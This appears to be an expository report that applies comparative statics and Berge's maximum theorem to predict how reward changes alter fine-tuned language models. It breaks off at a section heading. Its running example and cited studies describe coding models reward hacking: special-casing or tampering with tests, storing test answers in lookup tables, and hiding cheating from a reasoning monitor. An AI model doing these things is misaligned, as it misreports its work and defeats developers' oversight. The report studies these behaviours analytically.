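# Comparative Statics and Parametric Optimization for Predicting How Trained AI Models Respond to Changed Objectives

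## How an optimal choice depends on its objective, and how language models are fine-tuned

Comparative statics is the study of how the best choice changes when the problem changes. An economist might compare a firm's choices before and after a new tax, or a family's choices before and after its income rises. Strulovici and Weber's *Generalized Monotonicity Analysis* describes the subject as the comparison of a model's predictions, usually solutions to an optimization or equilibrium problem, at different parameter values. Mathematicians study the same question as parametric optimization. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers keep revising the objectives they train models towards, and would like to predict how each revision will change a model's behaviour.

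Suppose a firm is the only seller of some product. It can sell q units at 100 − q dollars each, and each unit costs 20 dollars to make. Its profit is (100 − q)q − 20q, which is highest at 40 units. If the government charges a tax of t dollars on every unit, profit becomes (100 − q)q − 20q − tq, which is highest at q = (80 − t)/2. A tax of 10 dollars therefore cuts output from 40 units to 35 and raises the price from 60 dollars to 65. These figures depend on the invented demand curve, but Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, proves a general result which implies that a tax on each unit never raises the profit-maximizing output, whatever the demand curve.

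Economists drew comparisons like this as supply and demand graphs from about 1870. John Hicks, in *Value and Capital* (1939), and Paul Samuelson, in a 1941 article and then in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), turned them into a formal method. It is called "statics" because it compares two resting points and leaves out how the firm or the market gets from one to the other. A predicted new equilibrium is useful only if the market actually moves there, so Samuelson tied the predictions to conditions under which the adjustment settles down. The same concern applies to trained models, where the adjustment is the training run.

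### Parameter, objective, optimal set and value function

Write t for the parameter, a quantity that the chooser takes as given and that changes the objective. The objective f(x, t) gives every possible choice x a score at that value of t. From these two come the objects that the theory is about:

- The optimal set, X*(t) = argmax f(x, t), contains all the choices that reach the highest score.
- The value function, V(t) = max f(x, t), is that highest score.

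For the firm, t is the tax and f is profit. The optimal set contains a single number, (80 − t)/2, and the value function is (80 − t)²/4, so the maximum profit falls from 1,600 dollars without the tax to 1,225 dollars with a tax of 10.

Knowing the value of the best choice tells you little about what that choice is. There can also be more than one optimal choice. A parameter value where this happens is called a tie, and a rule that picks one of the optimal choices is called a selection. The rule can be unwritten, as when a firm that is indifferent between two factory sizes still builds one of them.

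### How developers fine-tune a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute probabilities for the next token. Engineers often call the numbers inside the network its parameters, as *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) does. This report calls them weights, written w, to avoid confusion with the parameter t.

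Developers first set the weights by pre-training the network to predict a huge collection of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pre-trained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant or a coding agent, and the reference model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning.

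The probability of a whole output, given its input, is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these probabilities as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy, π, gives the probability of each output for each input, and a reward, r, is a number that scores an output. The usual objective is the expected reward J(π), the average score of outputs drawn from the policy. Lambert writes the best attainable value as J* = max J(π), which is the value function again, with the policy as the choice variable instead of the firm's output. Which quantity serves as the parameter depends on the training method.

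In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, developers collect inputs with example outputs and train the network to give those outputs high probability. The loss function, which training minimizes, is the same as in pre-training, except that the network does not learn to predict the inputs. It includes no reward. The objective's parameter is the data mixture, meaning which examples are included and in what proportions, so changing the mixture changes the objective. If 100 demonstrations of the same task contain 70 of one kind, 5 of another and 25 of a third, the policy that fits them best gives those kinds probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, and a small change in the mixture changes these probabilities slightly. The proportions of different tasks also matter, because one set of weights has to handle them all. In one stage of training DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, the developers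 used about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general queries.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. The language model then produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Most versions also include a KL penalty, a charge on how far the trained policy's probabilities depart from the reference model's:

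maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r] is the expected reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original model.

In RLHF, the parameter can be β, the reward model, or the reward weights, which set how much each component of the reward counts when there is more than one. Developers can change any of these, and may change the reward model unintentionally. Türkoğlu notes that about 40 people, mostly English-speaking, supplied the human judgements for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard. Other people might have preferred other answers, which would have led to a different reward. Whoever supplies the judgements, the reward is a proxy for the true objective, which is what the designers want.

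**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** doesn't need a reward model because it uses tasks where a program can check the output. For some tasks, such as mathematics problems and coding, the program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. Lambert describes the core of the method as sampling several answers to each problem, adjusting the weights towards the correct ones, and repeating, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems. Many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty here so the model can explore more.

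The parameter in RLVR is what the grader tests, what it penalizes and by how much. Sometimes the parameter is a number in a formula. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) discusses a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token the reasoning is over or under the requested length. A correct answer whose reasoning runs 1,000 tokens over earns 0.70, or 0.40 if the penalty per token is doubled.

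**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of data as RLHF, pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, but skips the reward model. Training raises the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's, measured against the same ratio in the reference model. Lambert derives this rule from the RLHF objective, assuming that the chance of someone preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. DPO therefore aims at the same optimum as RLHF. The parameter is the set of preference pairs, along with β. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the preferred outputs from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family. This choice of models implied a reward, though nobody wrote one down.

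These methods also differ in whose outputs the model learns from, which Zhao and colleagues make the main division of their survey. In SFT, and in DPO as developers commonly run it, the outputs come from people, other models or earlier versions of the model. In RLHF and RLVR, the model learns from its own outputs, so an output it never produces never receives a score, even if it would have scored highly.

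A finished model has usually gone through several of these stages. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples for SFT, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. More recently, some developers have trained separate specialists, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and then trained a single model to reproduce all their skills. "The objective" of a trained model is therefore a loose expression, because each stage has its own objective and starts from the model the previous stage produced. A clean comparison changes the objective of one stage and holds the rest fixed.

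### A coding model with three options

Now suppose that developers use RLVR on a coding model, and the model faces a hard task. It can do one of three things:

- **H**: attempt an honest solution. This earns 0.60 on average, because honest solutions to hard tasks sometimes fail.
- **C**: special-case the tests, that is, write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This earns 0.90, minus a penalty t that the grader imposes for it.
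- **D**: say that it cannot do the task. The grader gives some credit for candour, 0.30.

The reference model does these with probability 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25.

Although the numbers are invented, AI agents do have these options. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or write code that passed the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Their weights were fixed, so this figure corresponds to the reference model's 0.05 and doesn't measure the effect of t. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, and some agents stored the test answers in lookup tables instead of writing the real program.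 *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports more broadly that leading coding models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them.

If only the reward counts, C beats H when 0.90 − t is greater than 0.60, or when t is below 0.30. Above 0.30, H is best. D is never optimal, since H always earns 0.30 more. The table gives a few values, along with the margin by which the best choice beats the second best.

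| Penalty t | Reward of H | Reward of C | Reward of D | Optimal set | V(t) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | {C} | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | {C} | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | {H, C} | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | {H} | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | {H} | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The penalty acts as a tax on cheating. The firm trims its output a little for every dollar of tax, but here the best choice stays the same at penalties of 0.10 and 0.29, then switches completely at 0.30. The value function has no such jump. It falls gradually from 0.90 to 0.60 as the penalty rises to 0.30, then stays at 0.60.

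The same thing in terms of policies looks more dramatic. The expected reward is

J(π) = 0.60 π(H) + (0.90 − t) π(C) + 0.30 π(D).

With no penalty the reference model earns 0.54. The optimal policy earns 0.90, and it does so by cheating every time, where the reference model cheated one time in twenty. Raise the penalty from 0.29 to 0.31 and the reference model's expected reward drops by a thousandth, while the optimal policy moves all of its probability from C to H. At exactly 0.30 any division of the probability between H and C is optimal. (A KL penalty would soften the switch, because moving away from the reference model then has a price of its own.)

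Presumably the designers want H, and prefer D to C when H is out of reach. The proxy reward matches that ranking only when the penalty t is above 0.60. When t is between 0.30 and 0.60, the optimum is honest, but cheating still gets a higher reward than admitting failure. This does no harm as long as the reward for an honest attempt is 0.60. But on a task so hard that an honest attempt gets almost no reward, C is the best choice until the penalty reaches 0.60, so a penalty tuned on easier tasks could be too small.

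### Treating a trained model as an optimum

The calculations so far concern only a formula. Applying them to a real model requires assuming that **a trained model is roughly the solution of an optimization problem, so a change in the solution predicts the change in the model.** Xu makes a strong version of this assumption, modelling the fine-tuned language model as an optimal policy for its reward and asking how that policy changes when the reward does.

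The assumption is not literally true. Xu concedes that the theory describes the true optimal policy, while developers find policies with iterative algorithms that add noise at every step. But economists make the same kind of assumption about firms, few of which solve for the peak of a profit curve. Their predictions about taxes only require a firm's behaviour to change the way the optimum does. Similarly, a coding model that still cheats occasionally at a penalty of 0.40 is consistent with the theory if it cheats far less than it would have at 0.20.

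The analogy can break down in these ways:

- Training can stop short of the optimum: as Lambert points out, a model that always or never succeeds at a problem gives the algorithm no difference between its outputs to learn from.
- Several solutions can tie, and Xu argues that pass-or-fail rewards make this common, because a vast number of different outputs end in the same correct answer and earn the same reward.
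- The objective can leave some inputs out, since developers score a model only on the inputs that come up in training, and then the optimum puts no restriction on what the model does with the others.

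## When the best choice changes continuously and when it jumps

When the penalty for cheating passed 0.30, the coding model's best policy switched completely but the highest attainable reward hardly changed, which is typical. In 1959 Claude Berge proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the value function, which gives the highest attainable reward, never jumps. The set of optimal choices is only guaranteed to satisfy a weaker form of continuity, so the best choice can jump.

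### One flip and two kinds of continuity

If x is chosen between −1 and 1 to maximize tx, the best x is −1 when t is negative and 1 when t is positive. At t = 0, every x in the interval is optimal because tx is always zero. The best x therefore jumps from one end of the interval to the other as t changes sign, but the value function, |t|, is continuous, with a corner at zero.

Ordinary continuity applies to functions that return a single point, but here the function returns a set of optimal choices. Continuity for such a function is therefore divided into two separate properties, both of which describe what happens when the parameter moves slightly away from some value t₀.

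- **Upper hemicontinuity** means that no distant choice suddenly appears. Any open set that contains all of X*(t₀) also contains all of X*(t) when t is close enough to t₀.
- **Lower hemicontinuity** means that no member suddenly vanishes. Any open set that contains at least one member of X*(t₀) also contains at least one member of X*(t) when t is close enough to t₀.

At t = 0 the flip passes the first test because the whole interval is already optimal, so nearby values of t can't produce an optimum outside it. It fails the second test because x = 0.5 is optimal at t = 0, but the only optimum is 1 for any positive t and −1 for any negative t, however close t is to 0.

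Many authors use "semicontinuity" for the same ideas, and the definitions vary. Wilkins (2018), in *Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem*, traces upper and lower semicontinuity to separate 1932 papers by Kuratowski and Bouligand, and cites a count of five slightly different definitions of upper semicontinuity among economists.

### Berge's maximum theorem

Write F(t) for the feasible set, the choices available at parameter t. Suppose that

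1. the objective f(x, t) is continuous in x and t together;
2. F(t) is never empty and always compact, which for lists of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary;
3. F is continuous, meaning both upper and lower hemicontinuous.

Then the value function V(t) is continuous, and the optimal set X*(t) is non-empty, compact and upper hemicontinuous.

Berge's published statement of the theorem requires only that the objective be continuous in the choice, but, as Wilkins points out, the proof begins by assuming that it is continuous in the choice and the parameter jointly. Gérard Debreu included a version of the theorem in *Theory of Value* the same year and gave it an economic interpretation, in which t is an agent's environment, F(t) is the set of actions available to the agent in that environment, and f is the agent's gain.

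The coding example satisfies all three conditions. Each policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. The set of such policies is compact and doesn't depend on the penalty, and the expected reward is continuous in both the policy and the penalty. So the value function had to be continuous.

Each condition is needed. Without a continuous objective, for example, the value can jump. Suppose a student chooses an effort x between 0 and 1, earns 2 points for reaching a pass mark t, and loses x points for the effort. While the pass mark is between 0 and 1, the best effort is exactly t, which gives a total of 2 − t. Once the mark goes above 1, the student can't reach it and does best by making no effort, which gives a total of 0. The value therefore drops from 1 to 0 as the mark passes 1. This happens because the student suddenly gains 2 points at x = t, and a grader with a hard cut-off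 can cause the same problem.

Compactness keeps the best choice from going to infinity. For example, let x be any non-negative number, with score 1 − (1 − tx)². For positive t, the best choice is x = 1/t, which scores 1. This choice grows without limit as t approaches zero, but at t = 0 every choice scores 0, so the value drops from 1 to 0. This matters if the choice variable is a network's weights instead of its policy, because weights have no upper limit. A standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so the weights may be able to approach a policy that never cheats but not reach it. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) extends the theorem to feasible sets that aren't compact by placing compactness conditions on the objective's level sets instead (roughly, the choices that score at least a given amount).

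*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) gives two small examples that show why the theorem needs the feasible set to be both upper and lower hemicontinuous. In the first, only the choice 0 is available while t is below 1, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 becomes available at t = 1. This set is upper but not lower hemicontinuous, and if the objective is x, the maximum value jumps from 0 to 1. In the second, the whole interval is available while t is below 1, and only 0 remains at t = 1. This set is lower but not upper hemicontinuous, and the maximum value of the same objective drops from 1 to 0.

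A feasible set can also change abruptly even when the formulas that define it are smooth. Salas considers the points (x, y) with x ≥ −1, y ≤ 0 and sin(θ)·x ≤ cos(θ)·y. For angles θ between 0 and 90 degrees, these points form a triangle in which x is never above 0. At θ = 0, the last condition becomes y ≥ 0, so y must be 0 and x has no upper limit. With an added cap of x ≤ 10, the largest feasible x is 0 at every small positive angle and 10 at θ = 0.

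A developer who edits only the reward leaves the feasible set unchanged, because the model can still produce the same outputs. Taking a tool away from an agent can shrink that set, and Berge's theorem may not cover that change.

### Why limits of optimal choices stay optimal

To prove upper hemicontinuity, take parameters t₁, t₂, … that approach t, with an optimal choice xₙ at each tₙ, and suppose that these choices approach some x. We must then show that x is optimal at t.

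Let z be any choice that is feasible at t. Because F is lower hemicontinuous, there are choices zₙ, feasible at tₙ, that approach z. Each xₙ is optimal at tₙ, so f(xₙ, tₙ) ≥ f(zₙ, tₙ). Because f is continuous, taking the limit gives f(x, t) ≥ f(z, t). Since F is upper hemicontinuous and its sets include their boundaries, x is also feasible at t, and is therefore optimal there.

Compactness ensures that any sequence of optimal choices has a subsequence xₙ that converges to a limit x. The scores f(xₙ, tₙ) along that subsequence approach f(x, t), so the value function is also continuous.

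So **a jump requires a tie**. In the flip, the optimum is 1 at t = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so 1 must also be optimal at t = 0. Approaching 0 through negative t shows that −1 must be optimal there too. Likewise, H and C tie at a penalty of 0.30.

The argument still works if the objective is approximated, provided that the largest error across all choices and parameters shrinks to zero. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) studies the problem under more general notions of convergence and with a feasible set that is also approximated. Reward models are approximate objectives of this kind, since they are fitted to a limited number of human judgements.

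### Conditions that rule out jumps

Under Berge's conditions, if the optimum is unique at every parameter value, it changes continuously with the parameter. This is because the optimal set then always has one member, and upper hemicontinuity for such a set is ordinary continuity.

The usual way to guarantee uniqueness is to use a strictly concave objective on a convex set. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. An objective is strictly concave if any point between two different choices scores higher than the corresponding weighted average of their scores. Two different choices then can't tie for best, because the point halfway between them would score higher than both. The taxed firm's profit is strictly concave in its output, so its output fell smoothly as the tax rose.

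Both parts of the condition matter. Maximize −(x − t)², which is strictly concave, but allow only x = −1 and x = 1, and the best choice still flips at t = 0. The coding example has the opposite problem. Its policies form a convex set, but the expected reward is linear, so a mixture of two policies earns exactly the average of what they earn. (A KL penalty supplies the missing curvature.)

Even a continuous change can be steep enough to look like a jump. If we subtract 0.05x² from the objective in the flip example, the best choice is 10t while t is between −0.1 and 0.1, so x climbs from −1 to 1 instead of jumping. If we subtract only 0.0005x², x makes the same climb between t = −0.001 and t = 0.001. The change is still continuous, but a developer who changes t in steps of 0.01 would see a jump.

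### The margin as a safety distance

With finitely many choices, the best one stays the best until another matches its score. If it leads by a margin m and a change in the objective moves every choice's score by less than m/2, it stays the best, because its own score falls by less than m/2 and every other score rises by less than m/2.

At a penalty of 0.20, cheating earns a reward of 0.70 and an honest attempt earns 0.60. Cheating remains optimal if a revision to the grader changes each reward by less than 0.05, which is half the gap. This limit allows for the worst case, in which the reward for cheating falls while the reward for an honest attempt rises. Raising the penalty lowers only the reward for cheating, so that reward must fall by the full 0.10 to produce a tie. Adding one point to every reward doesn't change the ranking.

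The margin argument doesn't help when choices form a continuum. A firm that makes 39.99 units instead of the optimal 40 loses a hundredth of a cent, and it would lose even less by making a quantity closer to 40, so the margin is zero and the smallest tax moves the optimum. A language model with a cap on length has a finite number of possible outputs, but the best and second-best might differ only by a comma, so the margin between them could be tiny. The margin is more useful for comparing kinds of behaviour, such as honest attempts and cheating, than for comparing single outputs.

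### How common are ties?

If the objective can vary freely, exact ties are rare. Trinity College Dublin's *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity* (2024) gives the example of maximizing ux + vy over a square with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The signs of u and v determine the best corner, and a whole edge ties only when u or v is zero. This happens at only four points on the full circle of directions (u, v), so a direction drawn at random will miss them with probability one.

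This holds far beyond squares. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2010), in *Generic nondegeneracy in convex optimization*, recall and strengthen a classical result: for almost every linear term added to a convex function (all but a set of zero volume), the sum has at most one minimizer. So for almost every objective, a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints) has at most one solution. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) states that if the objective's coefficients come from a distribution with a density, and the feasible set is bounded, the solution is a single corner with probability one.

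A reward will hardly ever sit exactly on a tie, but a tie can easily lie between two versions of it, so jumps aren't rare. As the direction turns once around the circle, the best corner changes four times, each time at a tie. Raising the penalty on cheating from 0 to 0.70 likewise takes it through the tie at 0.30.

The results also assume that the objective can vary in every direction, but real graders are more rigid. A pass-or-fail grader assigns only two values, so all passing outputs tie, as Xu describes. Small revisions often leave such ties in place. A penalty for special-casing the tests separates cheating from honest work, but two honest solutions that both pass still earn the same reward. The length penalty that Xu discusses separates correct answers of different lengths but leaves those of equal length tied. Ties are normal with rewards like these, and a theorem about almost all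 objectives does not rule them out.

### Choosers that only get close

All of this concerns exact optima, which training is unlikely to reach. The near-optimal set is a more realistic object. For a tolerance ε, its strict version contains every feasible choice that scores above V(t) − ε.

When the feasible set is fixed, the set of strictly near-optimal choices is lower hemicontinuous, unlike the optimal set in the flip example. Suppose x is strictly near-optimal at t, so f(x, t) > V(t) − ε. Both sides of the inequality are continuous in t, so it still holds after a small enough change in t, and x stays in the set. Lignola and Morgan (2016), in *Inner Regularizations and Viscosity Solutions for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, state a more general version that lets the feasible set vary and doesn't require convexity.

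The strict inequality matters because honest attempts earn exactly 0.10 less than cheating at a penalty of 0.20. If the near-optimal set included choices that fall short by exactly 0.10, it would contain H at 0.20 but not at 0.19. The strict set already excludes H at 0.20, so lowering the penalty from there doesn't remove it. H does suddenly appear in the strict set just above 0.20, so that set isn't upper hemicontinuous. Lignola and Morgan show that the non-strict set is lower hemicontinuous too if the feasible sets are convex and the objective meets a curvature condition.

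With a tolerance of 0.05, the near-optimal choices in the flip are those above 0.95 at t = 1 and those above 0.5 at t = 0.1. By t = 0.02 they fill the whole interval. So the set gradually widens as t approaches the tie, then narrows towards the other end after it.

Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, prove that for linear programs on a bounded feasible set, any positive tolerance makes the near-optimal set fully continuous as the objective coefficients change. In their small example, the optimal solution at a parameter of −7.1 is the point (3, 1). At −7, the whole edge from (0, 0) to (3, 1) is optimal, so the smallest optimal value of the first variable drops from 3 to 0. If solutions within 0.05 of the minimum objective value are also accepted, that smallest value is already 1.5 at −7.1. Istace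 and colleagues argue that exact optimality often has no practical meaning, given the errors in data and solvers. However, when the parameter changes the coefficients of the constraints, jumps can remain whatever the tolerance.

The same problem occurs in finance. *Existence, uniqueness and stability of optimal portfolios of eligible assets* (2017) gives examples in which the best portfolio is severely unstable, and uses near-optimal portfolios as a remedy.

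The near-optimal set can still move quickly when the tolerance is small. *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) quotes a bound for convex problems on how far the set can move for a given change in the objective, and the bound grows like 1/ε as the tolerance ε shrinks. In the flip example, the edge of the near-optimal set moves at up to 4/ε units per unit of t, which is 80 for a tolerance of 0.05 and 800 for 0.005.

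For the coding model, the near-optimal set gives a range of cheating rates instead of a single prediction. The table shows the rates possible for policies whose expected reward is less than 0.05 below the maximum.

| Penalty t | Cheating at the exact optimum | Cheating within 0.05 of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | more than 83% |
| 0.20 | 100% | more than 50% |
| 0.30 | anything | anything |
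| 0.40 | 0% | less than 50% |
| 0.70 | 0% | less than 12.5% |

The margin m explains these numbers. Moving probability p from the best choice to other choices lowers the expected score by at least pm, so a policy that scores less than ε below the optimum gives the other choices a total probability of less than ε/m. At a penalty of 0.40, the margin is 0.10 and nearly half of the outputs could be cheating. A developer who wants a reliably honest model therefore needs a penalty well above the tie point. A penalty of 0.31, which is enough for an exact optimizer, would be nearly useless here.

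These policies earn nearly the same expected reward, but the designers care a great deal which one they get. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) measures this sort of risk in problems where one party sets the terms and another responds. It uses the gap between the first party's best and worst results across the second party's near-optimal responses. This gap changes continuously wherever the set of near-optimal responses does.

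A chooser that is only approximately optimal may also stay put when the objective crosses a tie, because it loses little by doing so. If no score changes by more than δ, a choice that was optimal before the change falls short of the new best by at most 2δ. When the penalty rises from 0.29 to 0.31, a model that always cheats earns 0.01 less than the best policy, and training might stop before correcting that. A chooser that does move can move gradually. In the flip, the rule "choose 10t, capped at −1 and 1" moves continuously from one end to the other and never loses more than 0.025. With a tolerance of 0.05, staying at −1 for a while past the tie, climbing gradually and jumping at once are all near-optimal, so the objective alone doesn't determine which of them happens near a tie.

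## Small changes in reward and large changes in the optimal policy

The coding model's best policy switched when the penalty crossed 0.30, because honest work and cheating tied there. Xu argues that language models trained by reinforcement learning are often at or near such ties, so a very small edit to the reward can greatly change their behaviour. The argument rests on Berge's theorem but must account for the fact that a language model picks its output one token at a time, so the value of an early token depends on the rewards for everything that can follow it.

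### The value of each token

Xu treats writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and r(s, a) is the reward for adding that token. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward from choosing a now and choosing optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

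Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the text with the new token added, and the maximum runs over the tokens a′ that could come next. The best tokens after s are the ones with the highest Q.

Now change the reward by at most e for every text and token, and let D be the largest resulting change in any Q. On the right-hand side, r moves by at most e. The maximum moves by at most D, because a maximum can't change by more than the largest change among the things it compares. So D ≤ e + γD, which gives

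D ≤ e / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, changing each reward by at most 0.001 changes the value of any token by at most 0.1. Adding exactly 0.001 to every reward raises the value of every token by the full 0.1, so the best token stays the same.

Developers of language models often don't discount. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which γ is 1 and the whole output gets a single reward when it ends. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is then infinite, so the bound is useless. Treating the whole output as one action avoids this problem. Nothing follows that action, so its value is its reward, which changes by at most e.

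Because Q changes continuously with the reward, Berge's theorem applies to the choice of token, and the set of best tokens is upper hemicontinuous. A token whose Q-value is m below the best can't become optimal unless some reward changes by at least (1 − γ)m/2.

If there is a single best token after every text, for the original reward and for all rewards near it, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward, as any unique optimum does. Xu takes this to mean that what the model writes will change in minor, predictable ways. The result is stronger for a language model. Tokens are discrete, so the best token can't change gradually into another, and the optimal policy stays exactly the same until the change in the reward is large enough to produce a tie for best token after some text.

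### How a tiny edit switches the policy

Suppose two tokens, a₁ and a₂, tie for best after some text s₀, and the policy picks a₁. Xu proves that, however small an edit to the reward we allow, some edit of that size makes a₂ the only best token. Editing a reward directly is awkward, because this also changes the value of the earlier tokens that lead to it. The proof therefore works backwards from the values:

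1. Add a small amount b to Q(s₀, a₂) and leave every other value alone.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for the reward: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′). The chosen values are then the optimal values for this reward.
3. Check that the new reward is close to the old one. Q moves by at most b and the maximum by at most b, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)b.

Under the new reward, a₂ beats a₁ by b. It also beats every other token, since none of them was better than a₁ before and none of their rewards has increased. The optimal policy must therefore switch to a₂, however small b is.

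In the coding example, suppose the first token of the program determines whether the solution is honest or special-cases the tests, both options have equal value, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To favour cheating by 0.001, the construction adds 0.001 to the reward for the token that starts the cheating program. It then subtracts 0.0009 from the reward for the previous token, so the value of the earlier text stays the same.

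A policy that splits its probability equally among the tied tokens also jumps. If m tokens tie, the edit moves (m − 1)/m of the probability onto a₂, which is half for two tokens and 99% for a hundred.

This shows that there is a tiny edit to the reward that switches the optimal policy, but other edits of the same size would favour a₁ and change nothing. The theorem also treats all tokens as equally far apart, so swapping "so" for "thus" counts as no smaller a change than swapping honest work for cheating.

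### From optimal policies to trained models

Xu uses these results to explain a range of failures in trained models, including sudden changes of style, fabricated reasoning and disregard for instructions. The explanation has these premises:

1. Training finds an optimal policy for its reward.
2. Many outputs tie for best, above all when the reward only records whether an answer is right or wrong.
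3. Ties break under tiny changes in the reward.

If all of these conditions hold, a tiny change in the reward can abruptly change what a trained model does. The construction above proves that ties break, but it does not show whether real rewards produce ties in practice or whether training responds to them as an optimizer would.

Right-or-wrong rewards make very many outputs tie, but which ones tie depends on the discount factor γ. Xu describes short and long reasoning that reach the same correct answer as equally good, but the theorems assume that γ is less than 1. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and γ is 0.99, a correct answer is worth 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.13 after 200. Short and long answers tie only without discounting, so Xu's description fits the common practice of training without it.

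The reward models in RLHF seldom produce exact ties. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, scored several answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Farah also scored below Jack Sock, who didn't win one. The model had ranked equally good answers more or less by accident, and a retrained one could easily rank them differently. If it reversed the order of two answers, they would tie at some point between the old reward and the new one.

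Training is least like optimization when outputs tie exactly. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each output. When a group's outputs all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, as *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) points out, so an exact tie doesn't push the model towards any of the tied outputs.

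When rewards differ even slightly, dividing by the standard deviation has the opposite effect. Suppose four outputs in a group of eight earn 1 and the other four earn 0.999. The average is 0.9995 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong. A negligible difference in reward can therefore push the model as hard as a large one, although implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which weakens the effect for still smaller differences. This supports Xu's conclusion, though through a mechanism that the theorems don't cover, and the model would still change over many updates instead of all at once.

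### What the experiments show

Xu ran a direct experiment with one model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles images and text. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and each kind had its own reward model. Xu trained a baseline, Model-1, then slightly edited the safety reward model, kept everything else the same and trained Model-2. Model-3 used the original reward models, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to label as unsafe or normal. Both new models differed widely from Model-1 on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data.

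The theory would lead us to expect these results, but they are weak evidence for it. Xu does not report the size of the edit to the reward. The theorem concerns the largest change for any output, and an edit that looks small on average could change a few scores a lot. Xu also does not report repeat runs with new random seeds. Two runs with the same reward can produce different models, so part of the gap between Model-1 and Model-2 may not come from the edit. Xu does mention that two training frameworks gave comparable final performance, which is mildly reassuring, but gives no figures, so we cannot compare that variation with the gap.

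Another mismatch is that dropping 200 prompts changes the data instead of the reward model, and it is hard to say how large a change in the objective this is. The training also included a KL penalty of strength 0.001, which makes the optimal policy unique, so the theorems about ties don't strictly apply, although under a weak penalty the optimal policy can still change sharply when the reward changes slightly. Xu acknowledges that the framework lacks a systematic quantitative test.

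Such a test would involve training several models on each version of the reward, with progressively smaller edits. If the edit crosses a tie, the change in behaviour should stay the same size as the edit shrinks, then vanish once the edit no longer reaches the tie. If the response is only steep, the change in behaviour should shrink along with the edit.

Much of the other evidence that Xu reviews involves changes in reward that may not have been small. Versions of OpenAI's o3-mini trained with a grader that checked only whether code passed its tests learned to tamper with the tests, and cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. Training with a grader that penalized tampering produced an honest model. In a related experiment, a model penalized for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating kept cheating but made its reasoning look innocent. Xu presents this switch from open to hidden cheating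 as a policy cliff, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown.

### Breaking a tie on purpose

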